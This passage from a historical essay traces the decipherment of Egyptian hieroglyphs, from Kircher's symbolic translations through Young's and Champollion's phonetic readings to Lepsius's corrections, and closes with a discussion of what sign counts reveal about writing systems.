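(There are stories that pranksters sent Kircher invented hieroglyphs, which he promptly translated. They would be perfect evidence here, but they are probably untrue. Beinlich traces one version to a letter of 1699, nearly twenty years after Kircher's death, and another to a dictionary of scholars from 1715 whose compiler was fond of anecdotes. The second version names the orientalist Andreas Müller as the culprit, and the surviving letters between Müller and Kircher contain no hint of it.)

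Kircher had some outside evidence. He knew Ammianus, the source of the translated royal boasts, and illustrated Ammianus's description of an obelisk's voyage to Rome. But Kircher scoffed at the idea that obelisks recorded such mundane things, according to Stolzenberg (2013), in *Athanasius Kircher and the Hieroglyphic Sphinx*. An obelisk now in the garden of the Villa Celimontana in Rome is inscribed with the names and titles of Ramesses II. Kircher's translation of it runs to more than 200 words, in which Osiris flows down through a series of worlds and people must wear a sacred tablet to protect the flow.

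### What contemporaries thought, and whether Kircher delayed anyone

*Oedipus Aegyptiacus* opens with seventy pages of tributes to Kircher in many languages. He collected them himself, so they are poor evidence of what scholars generally thought, but some of the admiration was real. In a letter of 1670, the young philosopher Leibniz called him an incomparable man who deserved immortality. By 1699, a correspondent was telling Leibniz about "another folly" of Kircher's, in addition to one Leibniz had mentioned.

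Doubts about Kircher had begun much earlier. Melchior Inchofer, the Jesuit who examined *Prodromus Coptus* for the censors, praised it extravagantly. But in 1645, before Kircher's great volumes of translations had appeared, Inchofer published a satire on his own order. It includes an "Egyptian wanderer" who sits on a wooden crocodile and spreads trifles about the moon, and Rowland thinks the resemblance to Kircher is unmistakable. Marestaing confirms that people contested and even mocked Kircher's readings during his lifetime.

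Another objection was that Kircher still treated the *Corpus Hermeticum* as ancient Egyptian wisdom. In 1614 the scholar Isaac Casaubon had shown that these Greek texts, which people attributed to the Egyptian sage Hermes Trismegistus, dated from early Christian times. But a reader could accept Casaubon's date and still believe that such a sage had existed and had hidden his wisdom in hieroglyphs.

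According to Stolzenberg, most of Kircher's seventeenth-century critics shared many of his ideas that now seem as absurd as his translations. Most scholars doubted that he had worked out how to read the hieroglyphs, but the prevailing view was still that they were symbols. Scholars therefore blamed a bad translation on the translator rather than on the symbolic theory.

This also makes it hard to blame Kircher for the delay. The symbolic theory was some 1,700 years old when he took it up, and scholars who thought his translations worthless held it too. He might still have done harm by making the subject disreputable. Erman wrote that the more serious scholars kept away from hieroglyphs while Kircher paraded his solutions, but he gave the symbolic theory as their reason, not Kircher, and he named none of them. In a popular 1954 book on decipherment, Johannes Friedrich reworked this remark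 so that the scholars seemed to be rejecting Kircher's translations. Beinlich observes that Friedrich did not name them either.

Besides his Coptic books, Kircher contributed a large number of published inscriptions. Champollion complained that the copies were imprecise, but Eco notes that Champollion used them for the obelisk on the Piazza Navona, so he read the emperor's title from Kircher's book. Beinlich calls Kircher a pioneer of decipherment, which seems generous for the translations, since they produced no correct readings. The symbolic theory would probably have lasted about as long without him. Stolzenberg finds that it was still dominant in the early eighteenth century.

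## Phonetic signs for foreign names only: from Warburton to Thomas Young

Between about 1740 and 1820, scholars revised the symbolic theory without abandoning it. They gave up the idea of a priestly secret and allowed that hieroglyphs might record sounds, but only in non-Egyptian names. This foreign-names theory was a great improvement on Kircher's because it produced some correct readings, though those readings also made its mistake harder to notice.

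### Warburton's practical writing

William Warburton, an English clergyman who later became a bishop, discussed hieroglyphs at length in *The Divine Legation of Moses*, a religious treatise of 1738–1741. He argued that all writing had begun with pictures and that the Egyptians invented hieroglyphs for practical purposes, not to hide religious secrets. He held that the phonetic script Clement of Alexandria had mentioned developed later, out of hieroglyphs.

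Warburton's argument made it respectable to expect royal boasts on an obelisk, an idea Kircher had scoffed at. It changed what scholars expected the inscriptions to be about but not how they thought the signs worked, since a picture can record a battle without recording any words. It also gave them a reason to look for sounds in the cursive Egyptian scripts rather than on the monuments.

### Cartouches and the comparison with Chinese

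Jean-Jacques Barthélemy, a French admirer of Warburton, suggested in 1762 that cartouches contained the names of kings or gods. He was right, but *Reading the Rosetta Stone* notes that he relied on two false observations. One was that the signs inside cartouches differed from all other hieroglyphs. If that had been true, reading the names would have helped little with the rest of an inscription. Joseph de Guignes, who believed that Chinese writing came from hieroglyphs, repeated the suggestion in 1785 and compared cartouches with a Chinese way of setting names apart from the text around them. In 1797 the Danish scholar Georg Zoëga, who also drew conclusions from the number of signs, proposed that some hieroglyphs were phonetic, but he did not try to read any.

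The comparison with Chinese led to some wild ideas. Count Palin, a Swedish diplomat, thought that translating the Psalms into Chinese and writing them in ancient Chinese characters would reproduce the papyri found with Egyptian mummies.

Antoine-Isaac Silvestre de Sacy, a leading orientalist in Paris, used the comparison more carefully. In 1811 one of his students, who was learning Chinese, told him that Chinese writers spelled foreign names, such as those of Jesuit missionaries, with characters chosen for their sound alone, and added a special mark to warn the reader. De Sacy proposed that the cartouche was the Egyptian version of this mark, and that names such as Ptolemy and Alexander were spelled by sound inside it. He remained convinced that the hieroglyphs outside cartouches were not phonetic.

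As an argument this is quite good. If every sign stands for an idea, a foreign name that means nothing in the local language is a real problem, and spelling it by sound is an obvious solution. The exception therefore fits the symbolic theory and even makes it more plausible. But de Sacy had misunderstood the cartouche. Egyptian scribes had been putting the names of native kings in cartouches for some two thousand years before the Greeks conquered the country. (Europeans were also wrong to think of Chinese characters as signs for ideas. They stand for words or parts of words, and most contain a clue to the pronunciation.)

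### The Rosetta Stone and the search for a demotic alphabet

French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone in July 1799, near the town of Rashid, or Rosetta, in the Nile delta. It carries a decree that Egyptian priests issued on 27 March 196 BC, the first anniversary of the coronation of the Greek king Ptolemy V, who was thirteen. The priests promised him their support in return for privileges. In the last sentence they ordered that the decree be carved in sacred, native and Greek characters, so modern readers knew that all three texts had the same content.

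Thomas Young observed in *An Account of Some Recent Discoveries in Hieroglyphical Literature, and Egyptian Antiquities* (1823) that the Greek text alone proved Warburton right about the purpose of hieroglyphs. The Greek text did not settle how the signs worked.

Most of the hieroglyphic text had broken off, so scholars started with the demotic text in the middle. De Sacy looked for groups of demotic signs that recurred in roughly the same places as the eleven mentions of Ptolemy in the Greek. He found the names Ptolemy and Alexander, published his results in 1802 and gave up. Johan David Åkerblad, a Swedish diplomat and former student of his, got further with the same method that year. He proposed an alphabet of 29 demotic signs, about half of them correct. With the help of Coptic he also recognized several ordinary words, including "temple", which showed that demotic, at least, could spell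 native words by sound.

De Sacy and Åkerblad both assumed that demotic was purely alphabetic. Greek authors had written that the Egyptians had an alphabet of twenty-five letters, and the Greek text of the Rosetta Stone seemed to confirm this by calling the demotic signs "letters of the country". De Sacy was discouraged to find far more than twenty-five signs in demotic, but he still believed in the alphabet. Åkerblad believed in it until he died. Young thought this was because Åkerblad had worked mainly from the opening of the decree, which consists largely of foreign names. Those names were spelled more or less alphabetically, and Åkerblad assumed that the rest of the text was too.

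Åkerblad had no such expectation for the hieroglyphs. He identified the numerals one, two and three at the end of the hieroglyphic text but otherwise hardly studied it, and he was inclined to accept Palin's interpretation.

### Why demotic had to be a mixed script

Young (1773–1829) was a London physician, now better known for his work on the wave theory of light. In 1813, while reviewing a German work on the world's languages, he read an editor's claim that the unknown language of the Stone could be reduced to an alphabet of little more than thirty letters. In the summer of 1814 he took a copy of the inscriptions to Worthing and studied Coptic, hoping to find this alphabet. Buchwald and Josefowicz's *Rosetta Stone* describes his talent for making lists that revealed new patterns in old material. He copied many Egyptian texts and set groups of signs side by side.

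In August 1815 Young wrote to de Sacy that nobody would ever find the demotic alphabet because "no such alphabet ever existed". He had noticed that some demotic signs on the Rosetta Stone were rough versions of hieroglyphs on the same stone, including a priest, a statue and a plough. Since these hieroglyphs were pictures of the things they meant, he thought their demotic counterparts were unlikely to be letters. But de Sacy and Åkerblad had shown that demotic spelled Greek names with letters, so Young concluded that it must contain both letters and signs derived from pictures.

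Stronger evidence came from papyri that the French had published after their expedition to Egypt. Young found the same religious chapters in several manuscripts, some written in clear pictures and others in signs that had become lines and flourishes. The versions matched character for character, so he could follow a sign from a recognizable picture to a few pen strokes. He was right on both points and well ahead of Champollion, who was still arguing in 1821 that the cursive scripts had no phonetic signs (Robinson, 2023, *Duelling with Champollion*).

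If demotic signs come from hieroglyphs, and some demotic signs are letters, then the hieroglyphs behind those letters may also have been phonetic. Young's conclusion about demotic should have raised this possibility for the whole script, but he accepted it only for foreign names. He thought of demotic as letters with picture signs scattered among them, like the special marks astronomers and chemists use for the things they mention most often. On that view, the letters and the pictures could have different histories.

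### Ptolemy, sign by sign

The surviving hieroglyphic text has six cartouches. Three contain the same eight signs, and the other three begin with those eight and add more. Young reasoned that the short version was the name Ptolemy and that the long one added the title that appears in the Greek, "living for ever, beloved of Ptah" (the chief god of Memphis). He then matched the eight signs with the demotic spelling of the name, for which Åkerblad had already proposed letters.

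| Sign, as Young described it | Young's value | His reason | Accepted value in this name |
|---|---|---|---|
| square block | P | Åkerblad's demotic P | *p* |
| semicircle | T | Åkerblad's demotic T | *t* |
| knot | none | scribes often left it out | *o* |
| lion | LO or OLE | Åkerblad's demotic LO | *l* |
| sign connected with "place" | M or MA | Åkerblad's demotic M, and Coptic *ma*, "place" | *m* |
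| two feathers | I or E | three demotic strokes with that sound | *i* |
| bent line | OS or OSH | resemblance in sound to the Coptic letter *shei* | *s* |

Young read the signs as P-T-OLE-MA-I-OS, which gave him "precisely PTOLEMAIOS", the Greek form of the name. But the scribe had written something like *Ptolmis*, with fewer vowels than the Greek. To recover all ten Greek letters, Young had to give the lion, the "place" sign and the bent line vowels that they did not have. Because he had already assigned the *o* to the lion, he dismissed as inessential the knot, which actually writes that *o*.

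Young found a second name on a ceiling at Karnak, in Thebes. There the name of Ptolemy and another name came before a group of signs that he knew from the Rosetta Stone to mean "saviour gods", the title of Ptolemy I and his wife Berenice. He could therefore identify the second name as Berenice without knowing how its signs sounded. His analysis of the signs was less successful. He suspected that the first one stood for a whole syllable, *bir*, the Coptic word for "basket", and compared the spelling to children's puzzles that mix words with pictures.

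Young obtained thirteen sound values from the two names. *Reading the Rosetta Stone* counts six of them as right, three as partly right and four as wrong. Champollion allowed him only four correct letters, while Young claimed nine. The values did not work well for other names. Young mistook *autokrator*, the title that Kircher had turned into a sentence about Osiris, for the name of Queen Arsinoe.

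He published his results anonymously in 1819 in "Egypt", an article for a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The article gave meanings for about 200 hieroglyphic words or groups and listed the thirteen sounds under the heading "Sounds?".

### Only foreign names to check

Henry Salt made the first independent check in 1819, when he used a list of some fifty of Young's explanations while exploring a temple at Dakki in Nubia. He found the "immortal Ptolemy" in the cartouches over the entrance, and the gods Hermes and Isis named beside them, as the Greek inscriptions there had led him to expect. But Salt recognized each group of signs as a whole, by its appearance, which he could have done even if none of the signs had a sound. His success therefore confirmed Young's meanings but did not test the sound values.

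To check a sound value, Young needed a name whose pronunciation he knew and which he could find in an Egyptian text. The Greek inscriptions gave him such names, but the ones he could locate in hieroglyphs belonged to the Greek dynasty, so every hieroglyphic name he could show to be phonetic was foreign. He would have found the same pattern if all Egyptian names had been phonetic, because he had no native name to test. Young concluded that scribes used phonetic signs because the names were foreign, a natural inference when the Chinese parallel had led everybody to expect it. He had noticed Åkerblad's mistake of generalizing from foreign names to the whole of demotic, but from the same narrow sample he wrongly concluded that the rest of the script must be different.

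Young did identify native kings, but he relied on ancient historians to tell him which king had built what. One was "Psammis", son of the pharaoh Necho, whom he thought he recognized in a splendid tomb that the explorer Giovanni Belzoni had opened at Thebes. Belzoni announced in 1820 that this proved Young's system "beyond doubt". The tomb actually belongs to Seti I, who lived almost seven hundred years earlier. Young later saw problems with the date, partly because the name appeared too early in a list of kings from Abydos. He could not detect the mistake from the signs, because he had not assigned them sounds that he could check against "Psammis".

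The foreign-names theory was, in principle, easy to refute. A scholar needed an Egyptian name or word from before the Greek conquest whose sound was known from Coptic or from a Greek list of pharaohs. If the hieroglyphs that spelled "Ptolemy" and "Berenice" also helped to spell it, that would cast doubt on the theory, and a handful of such cases would refute it.

Young already had hints of this kind. He had discovered that a semicircle and an oval at the end of a name marked it as female, whether it belonged to a native goddess or a Greek queen. He read the semicircle as T in "Ptolemy", and *t* is the Egyptian feminine ending. The name of the Egyptian god Ptah was a stronger hint. In the longer cartouches on the Stone, it begins with the block and the semicircle, the P and T of "Ptolemy". These examples were reasons to try the letters on ordinary Egyptian words, although a determined sceptic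 could have objected that both come from texts of the Greek period and that two shared signs might be a coincidence.

Why Young did not pursue them is open to dispute. A lecture summary, *Thomas Young and the Decipherment of Egyptian Hieroglyphs* (2018), draws on his unpublished notes of 1814 to argue that he could never have accepted that either Egyptian script recorded sounds before Alexander's conquest, because of his ideas about writing and language, formed partly by his training in Greek. This may well have been true at first, but "never" seems too strong, since in 1823 he was at least considering the possibility.

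By then Young had a Greek translation of a demotic contract, which identified more than thirty names, many of them Egyptian. He admitted that these names suggested alphabetic spelling was used more widely than he had inferred from the Stone. He also conceded that the Stone "exhibits, indeed, only foreign names" and so could reveal little about how Egyptians wrote their own.

In the same book Young discussed Champollion's proposal that a cartouche in the Abydos list spelled "Ramesses", the name of several kings who ruled long before the Greeks. He agreed that the signs could be read that way "without much violence", but objected that the circle supposedly standing for *Re* also came first in each of the seventeen names before it, and in every other name in the list whose beginning survived. He thought this objection insurmountable, though he hoped Champollion would find an answer. The answer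 was simply that these kings' names included the sun god Re, and scribes wrote the god's sign first out of respect.

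## Champollion's mixed script, and what he still got wrong

Jean-François Champollion knew Coptic far better than Young did, but at the start of the 1820s he was further from the answer. In April 1821 he published a short pamphlet on hieratic, the older of the two cursive scripts. Robinson considers two of its conclusions important. The first, that hieratic is a simplified form of hieroglyphic, is correct. The second, that its characters are "signs of things and not of sounds", is wrong, but it followed naturally from the first for anyone who assumed that hieroglyphs stand for ideas.

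Robinson thinks that Champollion soon noticed the mistake and probably did try, as people alleged, to withdraw the text and circulate only the plates. The pamphlet is rare, Champollion gave Young only the plates, and he did not mention the pamphlet in his *Letter to M. Dacier* of September 1822. But he had only partly changed his mind. On the first page of that letter, he still maintained that hieratic and demotic express ideas and not sounds, though he no longer claimed that there were no exceptions.

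Like de Sacy and Young, Champollion made an exception for foreign names. He now used the descent of the scripts to argue in the opposite direction. Demotic spelled Greek names by sound, its signs came from hieratic, and hieratic came from hieroglyphs, so some hieroglyphs had to be phonetic too. To find out which, he needed two hieroglyphic names that shared several letters.

### Ptolemy and Cleopatra

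The surviving hieroglyphs on the Rosetta Stone contain only one such name, Ptolemy. The second name came from an obelisk that the English collector William Bankes had shipped home from the island of Philae. One of its two different cartouches contains the name Ptolemy, and the other ends with the semicircle and oval that Young had recognized as the mark of a female name. The base has a Greek petition to a king Ptolemy and two queens, both called Cleopatra. The Greek does not translate the hieroglyphs, so reading the second cartouche as "Cleopatra" was a guess, though an obvious one.

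Champollion saw a copy in January 1822 and compared the two names letter by letter.

| Letter | Sign in "Cleopatra" | Sign in "Ptolemy" |
|---|---|---|
| K | quarter circle | absent |
| L | lion | lion |
| E | one feather | two feathers, for the Greek *ai* |
| O | knot | knot |
| P | square block | square block |
| A | hawk, twice | absent |
| T | hand | semicircle |
| R | mouth | absent |

If the signs are phonetic, the letters shared by "Ptolemy" and "Cleopatra" should have the same signs, and the signs for K and R should not appear in "Ptolemy". The signs fit these predictions, except that T has a different sign in each name. The comparison also corrected Young's treatment of the lion and the knot. In "Cleopatra" a feather stands between them, so the lion can only be L and the knot must be O.

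Champollion explained the two signs for T as homophones, different signs for the same sound, like the C and K in "Catherine" and "Katherine". This explanation needed independent evidence, since anybody can rescue a bad match by declaring two signs equivalent. Coptic gave him some support, because its word for "hand" is *tot* and its feminine article is *t*. He had better evidence for two signs that he read as S. Hieratic scribes wrote both with the same character, and one copy of a religious text could have the first sign where another copy had the second.

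Young had missed this chance partly through bad luck. Robinson explains that in the copy of the obelisk Young received, the first sign of "Cleopatra" was a T instead of a K. Young was busy with other work and did not pursue it.

Champollion then tried his values on a cartouche from Karnak and read AL?SE?TR?. He filled the gaps with K, N and S to get ALKSENTRS, Alexander, which was also how the demotic scribes had spelled the name. Three guesses in nine signs is a lot, but he tested the new values on other names and they worked. He went on to read the names of Berenice and a series of Roman emperors from Augustus to Antoninus Pius.

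Champollion could check his readings of the Roman names against the Greek inscriptions on coins that the emperors had minted in Egypt. In two cartouches at Ombos, he read "Emperor Caesar Nerva Trajan", with the surnames Germanicus and Dacicus, which is the wording on Trajan's Egyptian coins. On an obelisk in Rome, he read the name Sabina after signs that he took to mean "his wife". On another face he read the name of Hadrian, whose wife was called Sabina. Wrong sound values would be unlikely to produce matches like these.

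### What Champollion claimed in 1822

These readings show that hieroglyphs could spell foreign names, which Young already believed. The letter's full title limits it to the titles, names and surnames of Greek and Roman rulers. Champollion calls spelling sounds a secondary device within an "essentially ideographic" script, and he repeats de Sacy's comparison with Chinese. He was still defending the foreign-names theory, though with much better sound values for the signs.

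Champollion classed the water line and the semicircle as ideographic signs in native words, and supposed that scribes had borrowed their sounds to write foreign names. He already had evidence against this. He knew that in ordinary Egyptian texts the water line stood for *n*, the word for "of", and the semicircle for *t*, the feminine article, so each sign had the same sound in native words as in "Alexander" and "Ptolemy".

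Near the end of the letter, Champollion did go further. Polis, in *Deux siècles après Champollion*, quotes a sentence in which he declares himself certain that the same signs occur in much older ideographic texts and sometimes have the same sounds there. He gave no examples. Polis thinks he could already read some pharaohs' names and did not want to expose a system that he could not yet explain in full. (Robinson writes as if the letter contained the name of Ramesses, but Polis describes it as entirely devoted to Greek and Roman rulers.)

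The Egyptologist Quack (2025), in *Champollions Entzifferung. Ist 1822 das Epochenjahr?*, objects to dating the decipherment to 1822. In his view, Champollion had by then established the correct values of most one-consonant signs, as scribes used them in Greek and Roman names, but had only partly abandoned the symbolic theory. The results in the 1822 letter were not enough to read a single Egyptian text.

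### The quarrel with Young

Champollion presented his results to the Academy of Inscriptions in Paris on 27 September 1822, with Young sitting next to him. He mentioned Young's work on demotic and attempt at "Berenice", but not Young's analysis of "Ptolemy" or his discovery of the feminine ending, on which the identification of Cleopatra depended. Young replied in 1823 with a book that, according to its subtitle, included his own original alphabet, "As Extended by Mr Champollion". Champollion, who had seen only an advertisement for the book, wrote to Young, "I shall never consent to recognise any other original alphabet than my own".

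Bankes also felt cheated, because he had pencilled "Cleopatra" in the margin of the copy that Champollion used, and Champollion never acknowledged the note. Champollion may not have needed it, since the Greek petition named her and he had found a demotic spelling of her name in a papyrus.

In 1824 Champollion conceded that Young had been the first to publish the idea of phonetic signs in foreign names and to try it on Ptolemy and Berenice, "but without complete success". Robinson finds this accurate but grudging. He also thinks it incredible that Young's encyclopaedia article, which Champollion admitted studying in Paris in 1821–1822, had no real influence on him. Champollion certainly did not work in isolation. Madrigal (2024), in *De l'oubli à la redécouverte des hiéroglyphes égyptiens*, used the Champollion brothers' archives to show that he was continually in contact with other scholars.

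But this quarrel was about the first step, the phonetic spelling of foreign names, to which Young has a good claim. Champollion extended the phonetic reading to Egyptian words. Young followed that work with both admiration and doubt, and never claimed it as his own.

### Ramesses and Thutmose

A cartouche from the temple of Abu Simbel contains four signs. The first is a circle, which Champollion took for the sun. The last two are identical, and he knew the sign as S from the name "Ptolemy". The Coptic word for "sun" is *re*, so the name began with *re* and ended in *s-s*. Manetho, an Egyptian priest who wrote a history of his country in Greek in the third century BC, mentions kings called Ramesses. That name fitted the cartouche if the third sign was an M.

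A second cartouche began with an ibis, the symbol of the god Thoth, followed by the supposed M and an S. That gave "Thothmes", which resembles Tuthmosis, a king in Manetho whom Egyptologists now call Thutmose. The Rosetta Stone also supported the reading, because the M and S occur together there where the Greek text mentions birth, and the Coptic word for giving birth is *mise*.

These kings were Egyptians who ruled long before the Greeks arrived, so scribes had not reserved phonetic signs for foreigners. Each name also mixes two kinds of sign. The sun and the ibis stand for the gods' names as whole words, and the other signs add sounds.

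In the usual story, Champollion made this discovery on the morning of 14 September 1822, ran to his brother's office, shouted that he had done it, and collapsed for days. The oldest version dates from 1856, more than thirty years after the event, and in it Champollion is working on notes for his letter. The best-known version, in Hermine Hartleben's 1906 biography, was the first to connect the scene with the copies of inscriptions that contained the pharaohs' names. Polis keeps the date but treats the collapse as legend. Quack seriously doubts that Champollion had any sudden insight about Ramesses and Thutmose that morning, but a more gradual discovery would not make the readings any less sound.

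In the following months Champollion examined a vase inscribed in hieroglyphs and in Persian cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of the Persian Empire. The orientalist Antoine-Jean Saint-Martin read the cuneiform name as Xerxes, the Persian king of the fifth century BC, and the hieroglyphs that Champollion could identify matched it. The match shows that phonetic signs were in use before Alexander. It is sometimes also cited against the foreign-names theory, but Xerxes was as foreign as Ptolemy, so only the pharaohs' names are evidence against that theory.

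### Phonetic signs in ordinary words

Champollion found the name of Antinous, a companion of Hadrian who never ruled, spelled by sound without a cartouche, beside signs that looked ideographic. The name was foreign, but it showed that scribes could use phonetic signs in the middle of a text with nothing to mark them off. This was evidence against a remaining defense of the old view, that scribes spelled only royal names by sound and wrote everything else in ideograms.

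The comparison with Chinese also failed. The French scholar Abel Rémusat had recently shown that Chinese uses phonetic characters extensively, not just in foreign names, and that it builds a full vocabulary by combining its ideographic signs into many compound characters. Champollion saw few such compounds among the hieroglyphs, and his sign counts also made a purely ideographic script look doubtful.

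Champollion's best evidence came from spelling. He compared hieroglyphic texts that seemed to have the same content and noted wherever one scribe had used a different sign from another. The resulting list of interchangeable signs agreed with his table of signs that shared a sound in Greek and Roman names.

Champollion could do this test without understanding the texts or knowing how any word in them sounded. If the signs in ordinary texts stood for ideas, there was no reason for the same signs to be interchangeable there as in "Alexander" and "Caesar". Interchangeability alone would not have shown that signs stood for sounds, since two interchangeable signs might simply mean the same thing, and he could have explained his two signs for S that way in 1822. Historians date this work to between December 1822 and March 1823, and Champollion announced the result to the Academy in April 1823.

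He could now transcribe hundreds of ordinary words. Many resembled Coptic words whose meanings fit the context, a kind of check Young had never been able to make on native words.

Champollion published the full theory in early 1824 in *Précis du système hiéroglyphique des anciens Égyptiens*. In it he applied his phonetic alphabet to the names of gods, private persons and pharaohs, and to royal titles. He described the script as figurative, symbolic and phonetic at once, meaning that some signs stood for the things they depicted, some for ideas and some for sounds, all in the same text, the same sentence and almost the same word. People sometimes quote this description as if it came from his 1822 letter to Dacier, which makes that year look more decisive than it was. In a passage that Polis quotes, Champollion admitted that he had long shared the mistaken belief that the script consisted only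 of signs for ideas, until the evidence forced him to give it up.

According to Quack, even the *Précis* did not enable anyone to read and translate an Egyptian text accurately. Champollion sometimes extended phonetic readings too far, and the book contains the same sort of guesswork and error that people usually blame Young for. Quack also finds that the Rosetta Stone mattered more to the earlier attempts than to Champollion's final results. After the *Précis*, Champollion looked for more texts, first in Italian collections and then in Egypt in 1828 and 1829. He died in March 1832, and his brother published his grammar and dictionary.

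### More than 200 letters

Champollion believed until his death that every phonetic sign stood for a single sound. He had more than 200 phonetic signs, so he concluded that most sounds could be written in many ways. In fact, many of these signs stand for two or three consonants.

In "Ramesses", Champollion read the sign for *ms* as M. The S after it is a phonetic complement, which repeats the *s* already in the sign, so both readings produce the same name. Similarly, when scribes wrote *nfr* with the added signs for *f* and *r*, a reader using Champollion's rules would take the first sign for *n* and still get the right word. The rules failed only when a scribe wrote the *nfr* sign alone, which the reader would take for just *n*.

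Two features of Champollion's method help explain why he did not see this. He had learned the sounds from Greek and Roman names, which scribes spelled mainly with one-consonant signs and which had already misled Åkerblad and Young. He also thought that scribes chose a picture because its Egyptian name began with the right sound. On that principle any object could become a letter, so he expected to find many homophones. In the letter to Dacier he had allowed that a sign might stand for a whole syllable, but he made little use of the idea.

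He also treated ancient Egyptian as closer to Coptic than it was. In 1922 the Egyptologist Francis Llewellyn Griffith compared the distance between them to that between Latin and French. Champollion's transcriptions therefore sometimes gave good Coptic words, but more often meaningless or impossible ones. Young was fair when he wrote, after the meeting in Paris, that Champollion "appears to me to go too fast".

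The Prussian scholar Karl Richard Lepsius corrected the main fault in 1837, in an open letter to Ippolito Rosellini, who had travelled through Egypt with Champollion. Lepsius cut the list of one-consonant signs to thirty, explained that other signs stood for two or three consonants, and recognized that some signs were phonetic complements. Uljas (2025), in *Pioneers of Egyptian Language Studies*, adds that Lepsius showed the phonetic signs to be consonants, and that Emmanuel de Rougé settled the three classes of phonetic sign in 1867.

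This correction made the decipherment much easier to test. With more than 200 letters, and vowels to add as needed, a reader had considerable freedom to produce the word he hoped to find. He had far less freedom with thirty letters and a set of longer signs with fixed values. By 1851 de Rougé was translating complete inscriptions.

### Opponents and the Canopus Decree

Several scholars rejected Champollion's system altogether. Uljas describes them as a mixture of serious researchers, embittered opponents and eccentrics. Domenico Valeriani attacked it in 1823, defending the symbolic theory and Horapollo. Edme Jomard, a veteran of the French expedition to Egypt, refused to accept it. Julius Klaproth, an expert on Asian languages, complained in 1832 about the changes Champollion had made between editions. Denis-Auguste Affre, later archbishop of Paris, cited Klaproth with approval and found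 it hard to believe that hieroglyphs could be both phonetic and ideographic.

Some of their objections had substance. The astronomer John Williams argued in 1836 that Coptic was too far from the pharaohs' language to be of any use. He overstated the problem, but the distance did cause Champollion trouble. The critics were also right that he made changes between editions, though one would expect that from somebody correcting his mistakes.

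Gustav Seyffarth, a professor at Leipzig, made the opposite mistake to Valeriani's. He believed that every hieroglyph stood for the sound of a syllable. He also believed that demotic was the oldest of the Egyptian scripts. Uljas credits him with some accurate observations of grammar, including a correct description of one common verb form. But his translations were badly wrong even in 1860, when scholars who used Champollion's method were translating Egyptian literature quite accurately. He defended his system until his death in 1885.

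Other critics changed their minds. De Sacy, who had once called Champollion a fraud, fully accepted his method when he saw that it worked. Henry Salt, who had tested Young's list of meanings at Dakki, wrote in 1825 that studying Champollion's work had brought him "to a complete conviction of my error".

In 1866 Lepsius discovered another decree in hieroglyphs, demotic and Greek, the Canopus Decree, with all three texts largely intact. The Rosetta Stone could not provide a proper test of the decipherment, because most of its hieroglyphic text is missing and scholars had used its names to work out the first sound values. The Canopus Decree had played no part in the decipherment, and when Lepsius translated its long hieroglyphic text by the established method, the result agreed with the Greek.

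## What the number of signs can show about a script

Counting the signs of an unread script requires no bilingual text and no knowledge of the language, so scholars had fairly good counts for both Egyptian hieroglyphs and Maya glyphs before anyone could read them. Both counts are roughly what one would expect of a mixed script. Few people concluded from them that either script was mixed, partly because a sign count is weaker evidence than it looks.

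### From sounds to words

A language has a few dozen distinct sounds, usually more syllables than that, and many thousands of words. A script with a sign for each sound therefore needs tens of signs, and a script with a sign for each word needs thousands. These numbers refer to the sign inventory, which is the number of distinct signs in the script, not the number of signs in a text. A long English novel may contain a million letters, but the inventory is still 26.

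Syllabaries fall in between. A language with sixteen consonants and five vowels has 16 × 5 = 80 syllables of the type *ma* or *ki*, which is about the number that Maya scribes needed to write. Most syllabaries have between 40 and 100 signs, and some have more. Mixed scripts usually have several hundred signs in common use, a number that can't be calculated because it depends on how many words the scribes chose to write with a dedicated sign.

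| Script | What its signs stand for | Distinct signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | consonants | 22 |
| Arabic | mainly consonants | 28 |
| Russian | consonants and vowels | 33 |
| Japanese hiragana | syllables | 46 |
| Cherokee | syllables | 85 |
| Hittite cuneiform | words and syllables | about 375 |
| Egyptian hieroglyphs | words and consonants | about 600 in common use |
| Chinese | words or parts of words | 3,000 to 4,000 for everyday reading |

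Watkins, in *The Decipherment of Egyptian Hieroglyphic Text*, gives a common rule of thumb: twenty to thirty signs mean an alphabet, about eighty a syllabary, and several thousand a script like Chinese. The rule has no entry for anything between eighty and several thousand, which is where both Egyptian and Maya belong. (Watkins also calls Chinese "ideogramic", the old mistake about Chinese that misled de Sacy.)

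A sign count is better for ruling out types of script than for identifying one. No language has 600 distinct sounds or as few as 600 words, so a script with 600 common signs is neither a simple alphabet nor a system with one sign for each word. It could be a mixed script, but it could also be a syllabary. The modern Yi script of southwestern China is a syllabary with more than 800 signs, because it has separate signs for syllables that differ only in tone. A syllabary for English would need thousands of signs to cover syllables like "strength". Scholars therefore need to know roughly what a language's syllables are like to interpret a sign count. Coptic could give them some idea of this for Egyptian, and the living Mayan languages could do so for Maya.

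### Too few signs for words, too many for letters

The explorer Carsten Niebuhr, who visited Egypt in the 1760s, drew up the first systematic list of hieroglyphs, though it was incomplete. Zoëga made a fuller catalogue for his book of 1797 and concluded that there were too few signs for each to stand for one word. He thought they could represent a whole vocabulary only if each sign had several meanings or signs changed their meaning in combination. Young later made much the same inference and suggested that a word consisted of two or three hieroglyphs.

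The two men were right that most Egyptian words take several signs, but they could accept this and still believe in ideograms. A reader who thinks that one picture expresses one idea can just as easily think that two pictures together express a third idea, as "fire" and "arm" do in "firearm". The count ruled out one version of the symbolic theory, and a slightly more complicated version replaced it.

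Champollion also compared the surviving hieroglyphs on the Rosetta Stone with the corresponding Greek, which he could read. He counted 1,419 hieroglyphs and 486 Greek words, or almost three signs to a word. Languages never match word for word, but Greek is not so much more compact than Egyptian that this could explain the ratio. The signs on the Stone therefore generally stood for something smaller than a word. Zoëga's idea of combinations is still consistent with these counts, but only if it applies to nearly every word in the decree.

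According to Watkins, Champollion also divided the hieroglyphs into groups and found 180 of them. Watkins takes this as proof that the script was not alphabetic, since an alphabetic text should have about as many groups as the Greek has words. That argument is poor because Egyptian writing has no spaces. Anyone who cannot yet read it has to guess where each word ends, and the number of groups depends on those guesses.

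The number of different signs among the 1,419 is better evidence against an alphabet. Accounts usually put it at 166, though some popular ones say 66. The larger number is much more plausible, since one-consonant signs alone would make up a good part of the 66, leaving few for determinatives, numerals and signs for more than one consonant. Either number is too large for an ordinary alphabet. Champollion put the total for the whole script at about 860.

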